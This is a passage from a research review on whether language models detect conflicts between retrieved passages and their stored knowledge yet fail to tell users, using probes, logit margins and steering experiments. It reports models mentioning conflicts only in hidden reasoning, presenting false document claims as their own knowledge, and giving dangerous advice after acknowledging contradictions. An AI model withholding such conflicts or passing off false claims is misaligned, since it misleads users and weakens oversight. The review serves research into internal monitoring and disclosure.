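How believable the false claim was made a much larger difference. All five models rated each encyclopedia-style document from 0, for a scientifically impossible claim, to 3, for one that already agrees with established knowledge. Luo and colleagues averaged the ratings and compared them with the responses to high-stakes requests. Flagging was nearly universal for the least plausible documents but fell to about 25% for the most plausible, with a decline in every model. Compliance rose from about 80% to nearly 100%, almost entirely because Sonnet stopped refusing.

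Luo and colleagues conclude that models silently go along with the subtle falsehoods that users are least likely to catch. In the worst cases, though, the document may have persuaded the model, leaving it no disagreement to disclose. These cases are rated 3, which means that the model read the false document and judged its claim to be true, even though it usually chose the right answer when it saw only the question. Persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because some models rated a document fully plausible and then raised a conflict when asked to use it. If a conflict probe on the model's activations still gave high scores on the most plausible documents, the contradiction would be detectable in the model even after the model had stopped mentioning it.

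The experiment didn't vary plausibility independently, so the documents rated most plausible may also differ from the others in topic or difficulty. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues did vary plausibility and found that plausible contradictions lowered accuracy more than implausible ones, but they didn't measure whether models told the user about the conflict.

The plausibility effect also makes a probe less useful if it detects implausible answers instead of conflicts with stored knowledge. Such a probe would work best on the documents that models already flag and worst on those where the user gets no warning.

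### What the reasoning mentions and the answer leaves out

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged more conflicts in their reasoning than in the justifications they gave users. Luo and colleagues interpret this gap as models detecting conflicts but failing to report them. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so users may not learn of these conflicts. Claude, however, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning, so written reasoning evidently doesn't include everything a model goes on to disclose. Companies also often release only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, which makes the traces hard to compare.

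In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, instead of documents. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint to a wrong answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The rate of mentioning the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

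The size of this gap depends on how acknowledgements are counted. Young counted a text as acknowledging a hint if it contained a keyword such as "professor" or "source". The reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens, so it has many more chances to include one of these words than a short answer. A model can also mention a hint without recognising that the hint conflicts with its stored knowledge.

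There is little evidence that models often conclude that a document is false and then present it as true. The best evidence comes from *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), in which eight models, some of them the same system with and without internal reasoning, answered PopQA questions after seeing a false answer attributed to a document. A search of 2,263 responses that followed the document found only one confirmed case where the reasoning had rejected it. This doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues, because a model can mention a conflict in its reasoning, decide that the document is right, and then leave the conflict out of its answer.

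The reasoning is also a poor guide to why a model chose one source. Jeripity Venkata compared pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. With phrases such as "the document says" excluded, the reasoning in these pairs had a similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the two answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, under one instruction Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted a claim that the astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician, and under another it rejected the claim. It gave the same facts about his comet and his guitar teaching both times. Internal reasoning varied with the answer somewhat more than user-facing reasoning did, mainly because of Gemini.

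Some responses present the document's claim as the model's own knowledge, which is worse than not mentioning the conflict. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. A keyword search flagged such claims in 15.2% of the responses where Llama followed the document, and in 3.6% to 6.2% of those where the other models did. The true rates are lower, since about 40% of the hits Jeripity Venkata checked were false positives.

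Agents that search the web over many steps can also notice a conflict partway through but not mention it in their final answer. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which the underlying model confidently held a wrong answer. They compared Claude Code's behavior on these and other questions on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Running on Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code had an F1 score of 90% for recognising a gap in its knowledge partway through, but it acknowledged no uncertainty in any of its roughly 50 wrong final answers on the selected questions. An agent built on the much smaller Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B acknowledged uncertainty in 41% of its wrong answers.

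The 90% counts missing information as well as contradictions, and an agent encounters a contradiction only if its search finds the right evidence, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents notice context-memory conflicts. The GPT-5 judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 70% of the intermediate turns and 72% of the final answers.

### How much the prompt matters

Models disclose much more when prompted to. Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many documents, GPT-5 then acknowledged uncertainty in 60.7% of its wrong answers, up from 1.6%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

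In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with conflicting instructions. They told five models to adopt two opposing roles at once, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models mentioned a conflict or tension in 96% of responses. When given an ordinary task, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, they mentioned one in only half of their responses. Silence in an ordinary answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise a conflict. However, the models may not have noticed the conflict during the tasks, since the direct question invites a mention of tension.

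Models sometimes fail to mention a conflict because of the output format. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three open-weight models a saved user preference and a written procedure that disagreed, for instance about which server to use. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent disclosed nothing about the contradiction. But when agents acted by calling a tool, they wrote no accompanying text in 98.8% of runs, which left no place for a warning. Both this study and the one by Lee and colleagues put both sides of the conflict in the prompt, so neither tests disagreement with parametric knowledge.

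Pham Van and Tran use a "two-voiced" answer format, in which the model gives the passage's claim, its own stored knowledge, and whether the two conflict. With this format, Qwen flagged a conflict in 49.7% of its remaining wrong answers and Llama in 38.3%. The models also flagged a conflict on 12.7% (Qwen) and 14.2% (Llama) of the items where the passage was right. Pham Van and Tran call these false alarms, though some may accurately report that a correct passage contradicts the model's incorrect stored knowledge.

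### Acknowledging a contradiction and giving safe advice

Warning the user about a conflict does little good if the model then gives the same bad advice. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, using four-turn conversations where the model received newly retrieved documents at each turn, some of them containing false reassurances. In one conversation, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D and then about high doses. In the third turn, the user points out that the sources seem contradictory and asks which are correct, and in the fourth, asks what dose to take. The researchers recorded whether the third response acknowledged the contradiction and whether the fourth gave dangerous advice.

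Human annotators labelled 50 conversations for each of four models. They agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.66 for danger and 0.71 for acknowledgement. The table gives the reported percentages.

| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction | Gave dangerous advice | Dangerous after acknowledging | Dangerous without acknowledging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
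| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 | 15.0 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.0 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 11.3 |

These figures can't all be right, though at face value they show that acknowledging the contradiction made almost no difference to the advice. Mistral acknowledged the contradiction in 8% of 50 conversations, which is four, so the share of those that ended in dangerous advice must be a multiple of 25%, not 6.3%.

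Even if the percentages were sound, the samples would be too small to establish that acknowledging a conflict is unrelated to giving dangerous advice. Across the four models, about 36 conversations included an acknowledgement and 164 didn't. With an average danger rate of 12.5%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups' rates is about 12 percentage points. The data therefore can't rule out that acknowledgement nearly eliminates dangerous advice or doubles it.

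The automated scores cover 216 conversations per model, but the main judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, agreed with human labels only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.12). It often labelled discussions of risks as dangerous advice, and it put Qwen2.5-7B's danger rate at 67%, against 15% in the human labels. A keyword search measured acknowledgement, and the word "however" accounted for 41% to 68% of its matches. These scores also show no reliable link between acknowledgement and safety in the four models. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, acknowledgement was associated with a higher danger rate.

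Yu and colleagues use the term pseudo-reconciliation for responses that acknowledge a contradiction and recommend something dangerous anyway. They report that this becomes more common as Qwen2.5 gets larger. In the human labels, it rises from 3 of the 9 conversations in which the model acknowledged the contradiction at 1.5 billion parameters to 10 of 11 at 32 billion. The count of ten is inconsistent with the danger rate for the 32-billion-parameter sample, since 24% of 25 conversations is only six dangerous responses.

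The design also provides little evidence about whether models notice context-memory conflicts. The user's third message states the contradiction, so a model can acknowledge it by repeating what the user wrote. The conflicts are mostly between documents, and the researchers didn't first check what each model knew about the topic. The models are also all old, and include Qwen2.5, Llama 3, an early Mistral, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. According to the automated judge, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini almost never gave dangerous final advice under the ordinary prompt.

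Yu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models represent the danger internally and fail to act on it. Part of their evidence is that when Qwen2.5-7B's final advice was dangerous, it attended two to four times more to words such as "however" and "conflicting" from the third turn. This suggests that the model had not lost track of the contradiction, but attention to a word doesn't show how the word affected the advice.

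Their other evidence is a linear probe on the same model, which predicts from the hidden state at the third turn whether the final advice will be dangerous. On balanced data, its accuracy peaks at 0.645 at layer 0 and declines in deeper layers, whereas the conflict probes of Zhao and colleagues peak in the middle of the network. The model has done almost no processing at layer 0, which suggests that the probe relies on surface cues such as the identity of the last token.

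The probe's 200 examples also came from only six scripted conversations. If some topics led to dangerous advice more often than others, the probe could beat chance just by detecting the topic. And because the training labels recorded danger instead of contradiction, even a much more accurate probe wouldn't have shown that the model had noticed a conflict it didn't mention.

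## Experiments that measure the internal signal and the answer on the same items

To show that a model registered a contradiction but didn't report it, we need both an internal signal of the contradiction and an answer that doesn't mention it, from the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured the signal in small models, and Luo and colleagues measured the failure to report in much larger ones, so their results together don't establish the claim for any one model. Several experiments measure both at once. Most of them concern other judgements, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they help explain how information in a hidden state can fail to reach the answer.

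### What counts as noticing

At least three conditions bear on whether a model noticed a conflict, and each can hold without the others.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the conflict from the model's hidden state. This can be true even if no later layer uses that information.

A stronger condition is that changing the signal changes something the model does, as Shih and colleagues showed for the authority of a claim. But an effect isn't enough either. In experiments by Paraselli and colleagues, a passage weakened the stored answer, which could happen without any part of the model comparing it with the passage.

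The condition closest to the everyday meaning of the word is that the model can state a conflict when asked, and deny one when there is none. Lee and colleagues' direct questions about opposing roles can't test whether a model would deny a conflict, because all eight pairs of roles conflicted. A model that reports some tension between any two roles would have done equally well.

A model that replies correctly may still have compared the passage with its memory only because the question told it to. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites Comsa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, which requires a causal connection between the internal state and the report. It also cites work in which classifiers that saw only the input matched several introspection results. But it cites evidence, too, that models compute their stated confidence from a representation formed during the answer and held until someone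 asks. A conflict signal might persist in the same way, but that would need its own test.

A reasonable standard is that all three conditions hold for an item whose ordinary answer does not mention the conflict. Requiring the model to be able to state the conflict may be too strict, though, because it can fail to do so for a trivial reason.

### A model that always answers YES

The clearest example comes from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to say whether the conclusion followed, answering YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

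A linear probe on layer 18 still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The items came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure it hadn't trained on. They took the hidden state at the answer token, which would normally reveal the answer, but here every answer was the same word.

They then checked whether the verdict was also present in the model's own scores. If the model may answer only YES or NO, its choice depends on the logit margin

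m(x) = u · h(x)

where h(x) is the normalised final-layer state and u is the difference between the output weights for the two words. The model answers YES whenever m(x) is above zero. This margin needs no training, and it already ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The model favored YES less strongly for invalid conclusions, but never by enough to change the answer.

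If that is the problem, moving the cut-off should fix it. Villuri and colleagues fitted a cut-off on 29 structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The fitted cut-off was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only if YES got at least 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well, but that requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

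Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin moved to almost exactly zero and accuracy reached 81.9%, but the ranking of the items stayed largely the same, so the examples mainly moved the threshold. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, which suggests that reasoning improves accuracy in a way that moving the threshold can't.

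Larger models in the same family had no such threshold problem.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of free answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when answering freely because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin also shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. Even these gaps may overstate how much the output leaves out, since only the probe was trained on labelled examples.

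The 0.6B model was already biased toward YES before the training that rewards agreeable answers, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Such training alone therefore doesn't explain the constant YES.

### Plausibility can pass for a verdict

Much of the probe's 0.964 score reflects the conclusion itself rather than whether it follows from the premises. When Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusion alone, it still reached 0.817. Substituting premises from another problem gave 0.828. For negated conclusions, the probe reached 0.933 without any premises.

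The result was different when the false conclusion used the same words in different roles. On these items, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model does some of the checking. Such role swaps are a small minority of the items, so a high overall score can hide a different result on them.

The same concern applies to conflict probes trained on swapped passages, and conflict studies haven't included a comparison as direct as removing the premises.

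### Three reasons for an uninformative answer

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the probe with the margin.

| Case | Probe | Margin | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is wrong | High | High | A new cut-off or a better prompt |
| The output does not read the verdict | High | Near 0.5 | Access to hidden states |
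| The model computes no verdict | Low | Low | Neither of these |

The 0.6B model's failure on logic comes mostly from a wrong threshold, though a small part of the signal doesn't reach the output. To find a case with no verdict, Villuri and colleagues had the same model follow an ant moving around a grid and judge a statement about where the ant ended up. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the statement alone didn't show whether it was true. With four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, and the model again always answered YES. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The available signal on these short paths was weaker than on logic, but more of it was missing from the output.

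"No verdict" here means only that a linear probe couldn't find one. A verdict in a more complicated form would look the same.

The scheme also omits a failure that Villuri and colleagues themselves found. When they replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, one arrangement gave the 4B model a margin AUROC of 0.03, which means the margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. The model evidently had the right verdict but attached it to the wrong letter, and changing the threshold cannot correct that error.

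Across five models and 90 prompts that used meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The quality of the ranking varied much less. The wording of a yes-or-no question can therefore greatly change a model's results even when the model's information about the answer hardly changes.

### Why a free answer is harder to interpret

A one-word answer reveals almost nothing beyond the answer itself, so a probe that outperforms it must be using internal information. Longer answers contain many clues in their text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves and used keywords to label them correct or incorrect, a classifier using ten features of the text, such as length and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the hidden-state probes.

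Keyword-based labels partly measure how the answer looks, so they could favor either method. With more careful labels from two large language models, the text features did even better. For the 4B model, they reached 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness, against 0.818 for the hidden states. The text features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments that were obviously incomplete.

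Probes on the state before the answer did no better. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat all the probes on new material. The hidden states may still have held information about correctness, but the probe scores couldn't establish that they held any beyond what was visible.

To show that a model registers a conflict it doesn't disclose, a probe has to outperform a classifier that sees only the prompt and the answer. If a model follows a false passage but writes with unusual hesitation, a careful user could already detect the conflict from the answer.

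### Knowing and saying that a problem is unsolvable

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was more accurate, often above 90%, and the two signals differed. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) adapted the idea to mathematics, using 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions that lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction.

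One problem was to count the licence plates with two different letters and two different digits, with the added condition that the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B calculated an answer anyway. A "knowledge" probe, trained on whether problems are solvable, classified this one as unsolvable, but a "verbalization" probe, trained on whether the response treats the problem as unsolvable, classified it as solvable.

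Across seven models, the knowledge probe had an AUROC of 0.655 to 0.872, and the verbalization probe had an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.937. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.255 to 0.647. Telling the model that the problem might be unsolvable mostly affected the verbalization probe. In Gemma-4-31B, it changed only the verbalization probe's output in 34.6% of cases and only the knowledge probe's output in 6.6%, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two percentages were nearly equal.

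Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent knowing and saying separately. The cosine similarities only weakly support this, because two probes trained on different labels would learn somewhat different directions even from a single noisy signal. Both probes also used tokens from the response, which gives the verbalization probe an advantage because the model may already have written that something is missing.

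The signal affected processing in only some models. Adding the directions to the hidden states made the Qwen models abstain more on unsolvable problems. Without a restriction on when to apply the edit, the models also gave up on solvable ones. In Gemma and Llama, the edit changed the probes' outputs but not how often the models abstained.

A larger gap appears in a test of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. A probe on the last prompt token at layer 15 separated the two kinds with 97.4% balanced accuracy, yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and on 27% of the answerable ones. Its abstentions were therefore almost useless for telling which questions had answers.

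Some of those abstentions may have been sensible, since a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. The probe could also do well just by recognising the type of question, because the answerable questions came from existing question-answering benchmarks, while the unanswerable ones were often subjective, hypothetical or about the future. Among the unanswerable questions, those the model answered were on average further towards the "unanswerable" side of the internal direction than those it declined. This is evidence against the idea that the model abstains whenever the signal is strong enough.

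### Contradictory stories that get good ratings

Stories come closer to a conflict between a passage and what the model has already read. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from psychological research on reading. Both stories in a pair contain the same critical sentence, such as one in which Mary orders a cheeseburger. Only an earlier part differs, and in one version it contradicts that sentence. The critical sentence's wording therefore can't reveal which version the model is reading.

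The table gives the percentage accuracy of a probe at the end of that sentence, a probe at the end of the story, and the model's own judgement of coherence.

| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 70.7 |
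| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

The comparison between the first and last columns favors the probe, because the experimenters used their knowledge of where the contradiction was to choose where to apply it, while the model has to judge the whole story. The gap between the columns may therefore overstate how much the model knows but doesn't report. The gap is much smaller when the model's judgement is compared with the probe at the end, and in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B the model does better than the probe.

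A signal that fades by the end of the story may still be available, because later tokens can attend to the earlier sentence. The ratings suggest that models used it to different degrees. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-7B rated coherent stories 6.63 on average and contradictory ones 6.61, while Llama3.1-70B rated them 6.47 and 4.61. Llama3.1-70B separated the two groups, but its average rating for contradictory stories was still above the neutral point of 4.

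De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect unexpectedness rather than incoherence. The models were more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as old jeans in a formal restaurant, than to behavior that clashes with a character's traits. General knowledge is enough to make the jeans surprising, while Mary's order is odd only because of what the story said about her. In the version published at a 2026 conference, they add that the internal separation weakens when the stories differ more subtly.

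### Wrong answers that leave the right one decodable

The story experiment did not test whether the models used the internal signal. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested this in *Legible Failures*, using a task where the prompt assigns an action to each of eight names, adds 64 random tokens, and asks for one name's action. The assignments are new in every prompt, so the model can't answer from stored knowledge.

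In the 14 models that made enough errors to analyse, a probe on the hidden state identified the right action in about 32% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. Guessing among the eight actions in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time. When the experimenters changed only the name in the question, the probe's output usually changed to match, so it wasn't just detecting which actions the prompt mentioned.

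They then pushed the hidden state towards the action the probe had identified, without using the correct label. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, with gains ranging from under 1 point to 43. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors. In some models, then, the hidden state held a correct answer that the model hadn't given but could be made to give. Basu and colleagues largely failed to achieve this kind of correction with medical cases.

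On most errors, the probe didn't find the right action either. Ravulapalli and colleagues don't report how often the right action was the model's own second choice. If it usually was, much of this information was already in the output scores. Their results on predicting errors weakly suggest this. A score based on disagreement between the probe and the answer beat the model's confidence by 0.079 in AUROC, but it beat the entropy of the model's output by only 0.025, a difference that could be due to chance.

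### The three cases in context-memory conflict

Suppose we give Llama3-8B the passage naming Taiwan and ask, YES or NO, whether the passage contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. Any of the three cases could produce a NO.

If the model's threshold for answering YES were too high, it would answer NO to both the original passage and the altered one, but the margin would be closer to YES for the altered one. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models asked to detect context-memory conflicts tended to say there were none. When they did report a conflict they were nearly always right, but they missed many. A model that ranked passages well but had too high a threshold would produce this pattern, and so would a model that recognised only glaring conflicts. Telling these explanations apart requires the scores behind the answers.

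If the model's output doesn't use the internal conflict signal, a conflict probe would separate the two passages while the margin stayed near chance. Only then would detecting the conflict require access to hidden states. The small gaps that Villuri and colleagues found in larger models suggest that this is uncommon, but results on logic may not carry over to factual memory. Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) scored candidate answers to factual questions from both hidden states and token probabilities, and found a relative gap of 40% in favor of the hidden states. Detecting a conflict with stored facts may be more like this task than like logic.

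It is harder to recognise when a model computes no verdict about conflict than when it computes none about logic. A conflict probe can score highly by detecting odd text, or by detecting traces of two answers that the model never compares. Swapping the answers in passages about facts the model doesn't know would test for the effect of odd text, much as removing the premises did for logic. Testing whether the model compares the answers requires an intervention.

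The three cases don't cover ordinary answers. The model might correctly say YES when asked about the conflict but not mention it when asked only whom the US fought. An ordinary answer has no YES/NO threshold, because the model chooses among a vast number of possible sentences. Experimenters could approximate one by comparing the probability of a fixed sentence that discloses the conflict with that of a plain answer. If altered passages made the disclosing sentence relatively more likely, the signal would be reaching the output even when the model's actual answer didn't mention the conflict.

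Prompts that encourage disclosure might make a model more likely to report a conflict for every passage, including passages without one. Yu and colleagues found that giving Llama-3-8B permission to express uncertainty raised its rate of acknowledging contradictions from 24% to 92%, as measured by a keyword count. The count could rise just as much if the model had only become more likely to write "however". Measuring disclosure on passages without a conflict would show whether the increase is specific to contradictions.

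### The missing experiment

The decisive test would measure three things for each item in the same set of swapped passages: the conflict probe's score, the margin on a direct question about the conflict, and whether the model's free-form answer mentions the conflict.

The set would also need the original passages, and swaps on facts for which the model has no stable answer. The direct question would need a separate run, because it could prompt the model to make a comparison it wouldn't otherwise make. Asking it as both "Does the passage contradict…?" and "Does the passage agree…?" would reveal any general preference for YES or NO.

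The table lists the most informative outcomes for cases where the model's free response adopts the altered passage's answer without comment. This assumes that the probe gives low scores to swaps on facts the model doesn't know.

| Conflict probe | Margin on the direct question | Reply to the direct question | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Separates conflict from agreement | Correct | The model can state the conflict but doesn't volunteer it |
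| High | Separates conflict from agreement | Always NO | The threshold is wrong |
| High | Near chance | Uninformative | The output doesn't read the signal |
| Near chance | Near chance | Uninformative | There is no detectable verdict |
| Near chance | Separates conflict from agreement | Correct | The model compares the sources only when asked |

The first outcome would come closest to noticing without reporting, but it wouldn't show whether the reply depends on the signal. To test that, experimenters could put the direct question about the conflict at the end of the prompt, after the passage and the factual question, and alter the conflict signal at the tokens before it. If the reply about the conflict changed while the text stayed the same, the model would be reporting on a state that existed before the question. The edit would have to leave the internal traces of the two answers unchanged,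 because otherwise the reply might change only because the model was comparing different answers.

No published study appears to have made all three measurements on context-memory swaps. The closest is *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026), which gave Qwen 0.8B two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year Ireland became independent. A direction in the hidden states at layer 13 indicated which document the answer followed, with an AUROC of 0.994. Shifting the hidden states along this direction at one strength switched 41 of 200 answers to the second document and one away from it.

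Even when explicitly told to describe any disagreement, the model mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses. The direction that best predicted whether it would disclose the conflict was at layer 17, before the response began, whereas the source direction was clearest while the model was writing its answer. Assefa and Cho then took 109 prompts on which the model had ignored the instruction. Steering the model along the disclosure direction made it mention the conflict on up to 29 of them, and adding a second direction that discouraged one-sided answers raised this to 46.

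This is good evidence that choosing a source and disclosing a conflict depend on partly different signals in this model. It doesn't show that the model had registered the conflict in the 109 silent cases, because the source direction tracks which document the model followed, and a model can follow one document without registering that the other disagrees. The experiment didn't include a yes-or-no question about the conflict, so it can't rule out a wrong threshold. It also deliberately avoided parametric knowledge by restricting the 109 cases to questions the model couldn't answer without the documents.

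Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B register conflicts between passages, but the model reaches the right conclusion in only 24.8% of conflicts that require inference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 44.3% on the same items. A wrong conclusion may reflect weak reasoning about a conflict that the model has detected, since recognising that two passages disagree is not enough to determine which is right. The score also doesn't measure whether the model told the user about the conflict.

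## Tests of internal signals as triggers for abstention or warnings

Software that reads the model's internal conflict signal could warn the user about a conflict even when the model's answer doesn't mention it. The model wouldn't have to use the signal or be able to report it. The signal would only have to be right often enough, and the software would have to respond to it sensibly.

### How the system would work

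Suppose a user asks Llama3-8B whom the US fought in World War I, and a search tool adds a passage naming Taiwan to the prompt. When the model processes the last token of the prompt, monitoring software copies the hidden state at layer 14. A conflict probe gives that state a score between 0 and 1, and the software compares the score with a threshold before the model starts to answer. This adds very little computation compared with running the model.

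If the score is above the threshold, the software has four options:

- Warn. The model answers as usual, and the software adds a note that the passage may disagree with the model's stored knowledge.
- Abstain. The software stops the model and tells the user that it has no reliable answer.
- Show both answers. The software asks the question again without the passage and displays "Taiwan" next to "Germany".
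- Retrieve again. The software searches for more pages and checks which answer they support.

The second run needed to show both answers is also a check on the flag. If the answers match, the software can drop the flag before the user sees it.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If a missed conflict costs M and a false alarm costs F, a flag is worthwhile when the probability p of a conflict satisfies pM > (1 − p)F, which means

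p > F / (F + M)

If missing a conflict is nine times as bad as a needless warning, the software should flag any passage with more than a 10% probability of conflict. The probe's score needs adjusting before it can be used as this probability, because experimenters usually train probes on equal numbers of conflicting and agreeing passages, and conflicts may be much rarer in ordinary use. If conflicts make up a share π of queries, the software has to multiply the odds implied by the score by π/(1 − π). With π at 5%, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only 32%.

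### Why a warning suits a conflict better than abstention

Abstention makes sense when a model has no good basis for an answer, but in a conflict it may have one, because the passage may be correcting the model's outdated memory. A conflict signal doesn't indicate which source is wrong, and a stronger signal may not either. On the benchmark of Pham Van and Tran, the divergence between the two sources rose when the passage was wrong, but it was the same whether or not the model's own answer was right.

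The choice between the passage and the model's stored knowledge can be treated as a Bayesian decision. The odds that the passage is right start from how often passages are right in that deployment, and only evidence about which source is right can change them. A conflict signal that is equally strong whichever source is right leaves the odds unchanged.

Those starting odds can heavily favor one source. On that benchmark, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's closed-book answers were right 43.4% of the time and wrong 44.6% of the time. Suppose that 90% of passages are right, errors are independent, and two wrong answers never match. The sources then conflict on 49% of questions, and the passage is right in 82% of those conflicts. If the model follows its passages, software that makes it abstain on every conflict would withhold a correct answer about four times out of five. If only half the passages were right,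 the passage would be right in 34% of conflicts, memory in 33%, and neither in the rest, so abstaining would be much easier to defend. A warning is tolerable in either case because the user keeps the answer and can check it.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing a source instead. It scores how well the model can answer the question by itself, relies on the model's memory if the score is above 0.7, and otherwise examines the passage. The same cut-off applied to all three models tested. But scores were also relatively high when the passage had corrected a wrong memory, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the memory is right. A source probe wouldn't establish this either, because it predicts which source the answer will follow. Such probes have also transferred weakly between tasks. Brink and colleagues did, however, find more errors when their probe indicated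 reliance on a misleading paragraph.

### False alarms when conflicts are rare

How well a probe works as a trigger depends heavily on the share of queries that contain a conflict. Suppose a service handles 10,000 queries and 500 of them (5%) contain one. A sensitive probe might catch 90% of the conflicts and raise a false alarm on 10% of the other queries, while a strict one might catch 50% and raise a false alarm on 1%.

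| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts caught, out of 500 | 450 | 250 |
| False alarms, out of 9,500 | 950 | 95 |
| Total flags | 1,400 | 345 |
| Share of flags that are real | 32% | 72% |

The two columns could nearly describe the same probe at two different thresholds. If the scores for both kinds of query are normally distributed with equal spread, either column implies an AUROC of about 0.95 or 0.96. A probe with an AUROC that high can therefore still be wrong two out of three times when it raises a flag.

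The sensitive column roughly matches what Zhao and colleagues' 90% accuracy would give if the error rate were the same for both kinds of passage. Probes do worse on unfamiliar data. The Llama 3.1 probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* was 82% accurate on one of the datasets it hadn't trained on. With equal error rates, that probe would raise 2,120 flags here, and 19% of them would be correct.

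The 5% is only an assumption. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 25% of web-retrieved contexts contain conflicting information, though this counts sources that disagree with each other. If 25% of queries contained a context-memory conflict, 75% of the sensitive probe's flags would be real. If 49% did, as in the earlier calculation, about 90% of the flags would be real, but half of all answers would carry a warning, and users would probably stop paying attention to it.

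Running flagged queries a second time without the passage could remove many of the false alarms. The sensitive setting would then need 1,400 extra runs, instead of the 10,000 needed to check every query, and users would see far fewer than 1,400 warnings. But a closed-book run takes fairly little compute because the model has no passage to process, so a conflict probe has to be judged against the simple alternative of running every query twice.

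### Tests with passages that contradict the model

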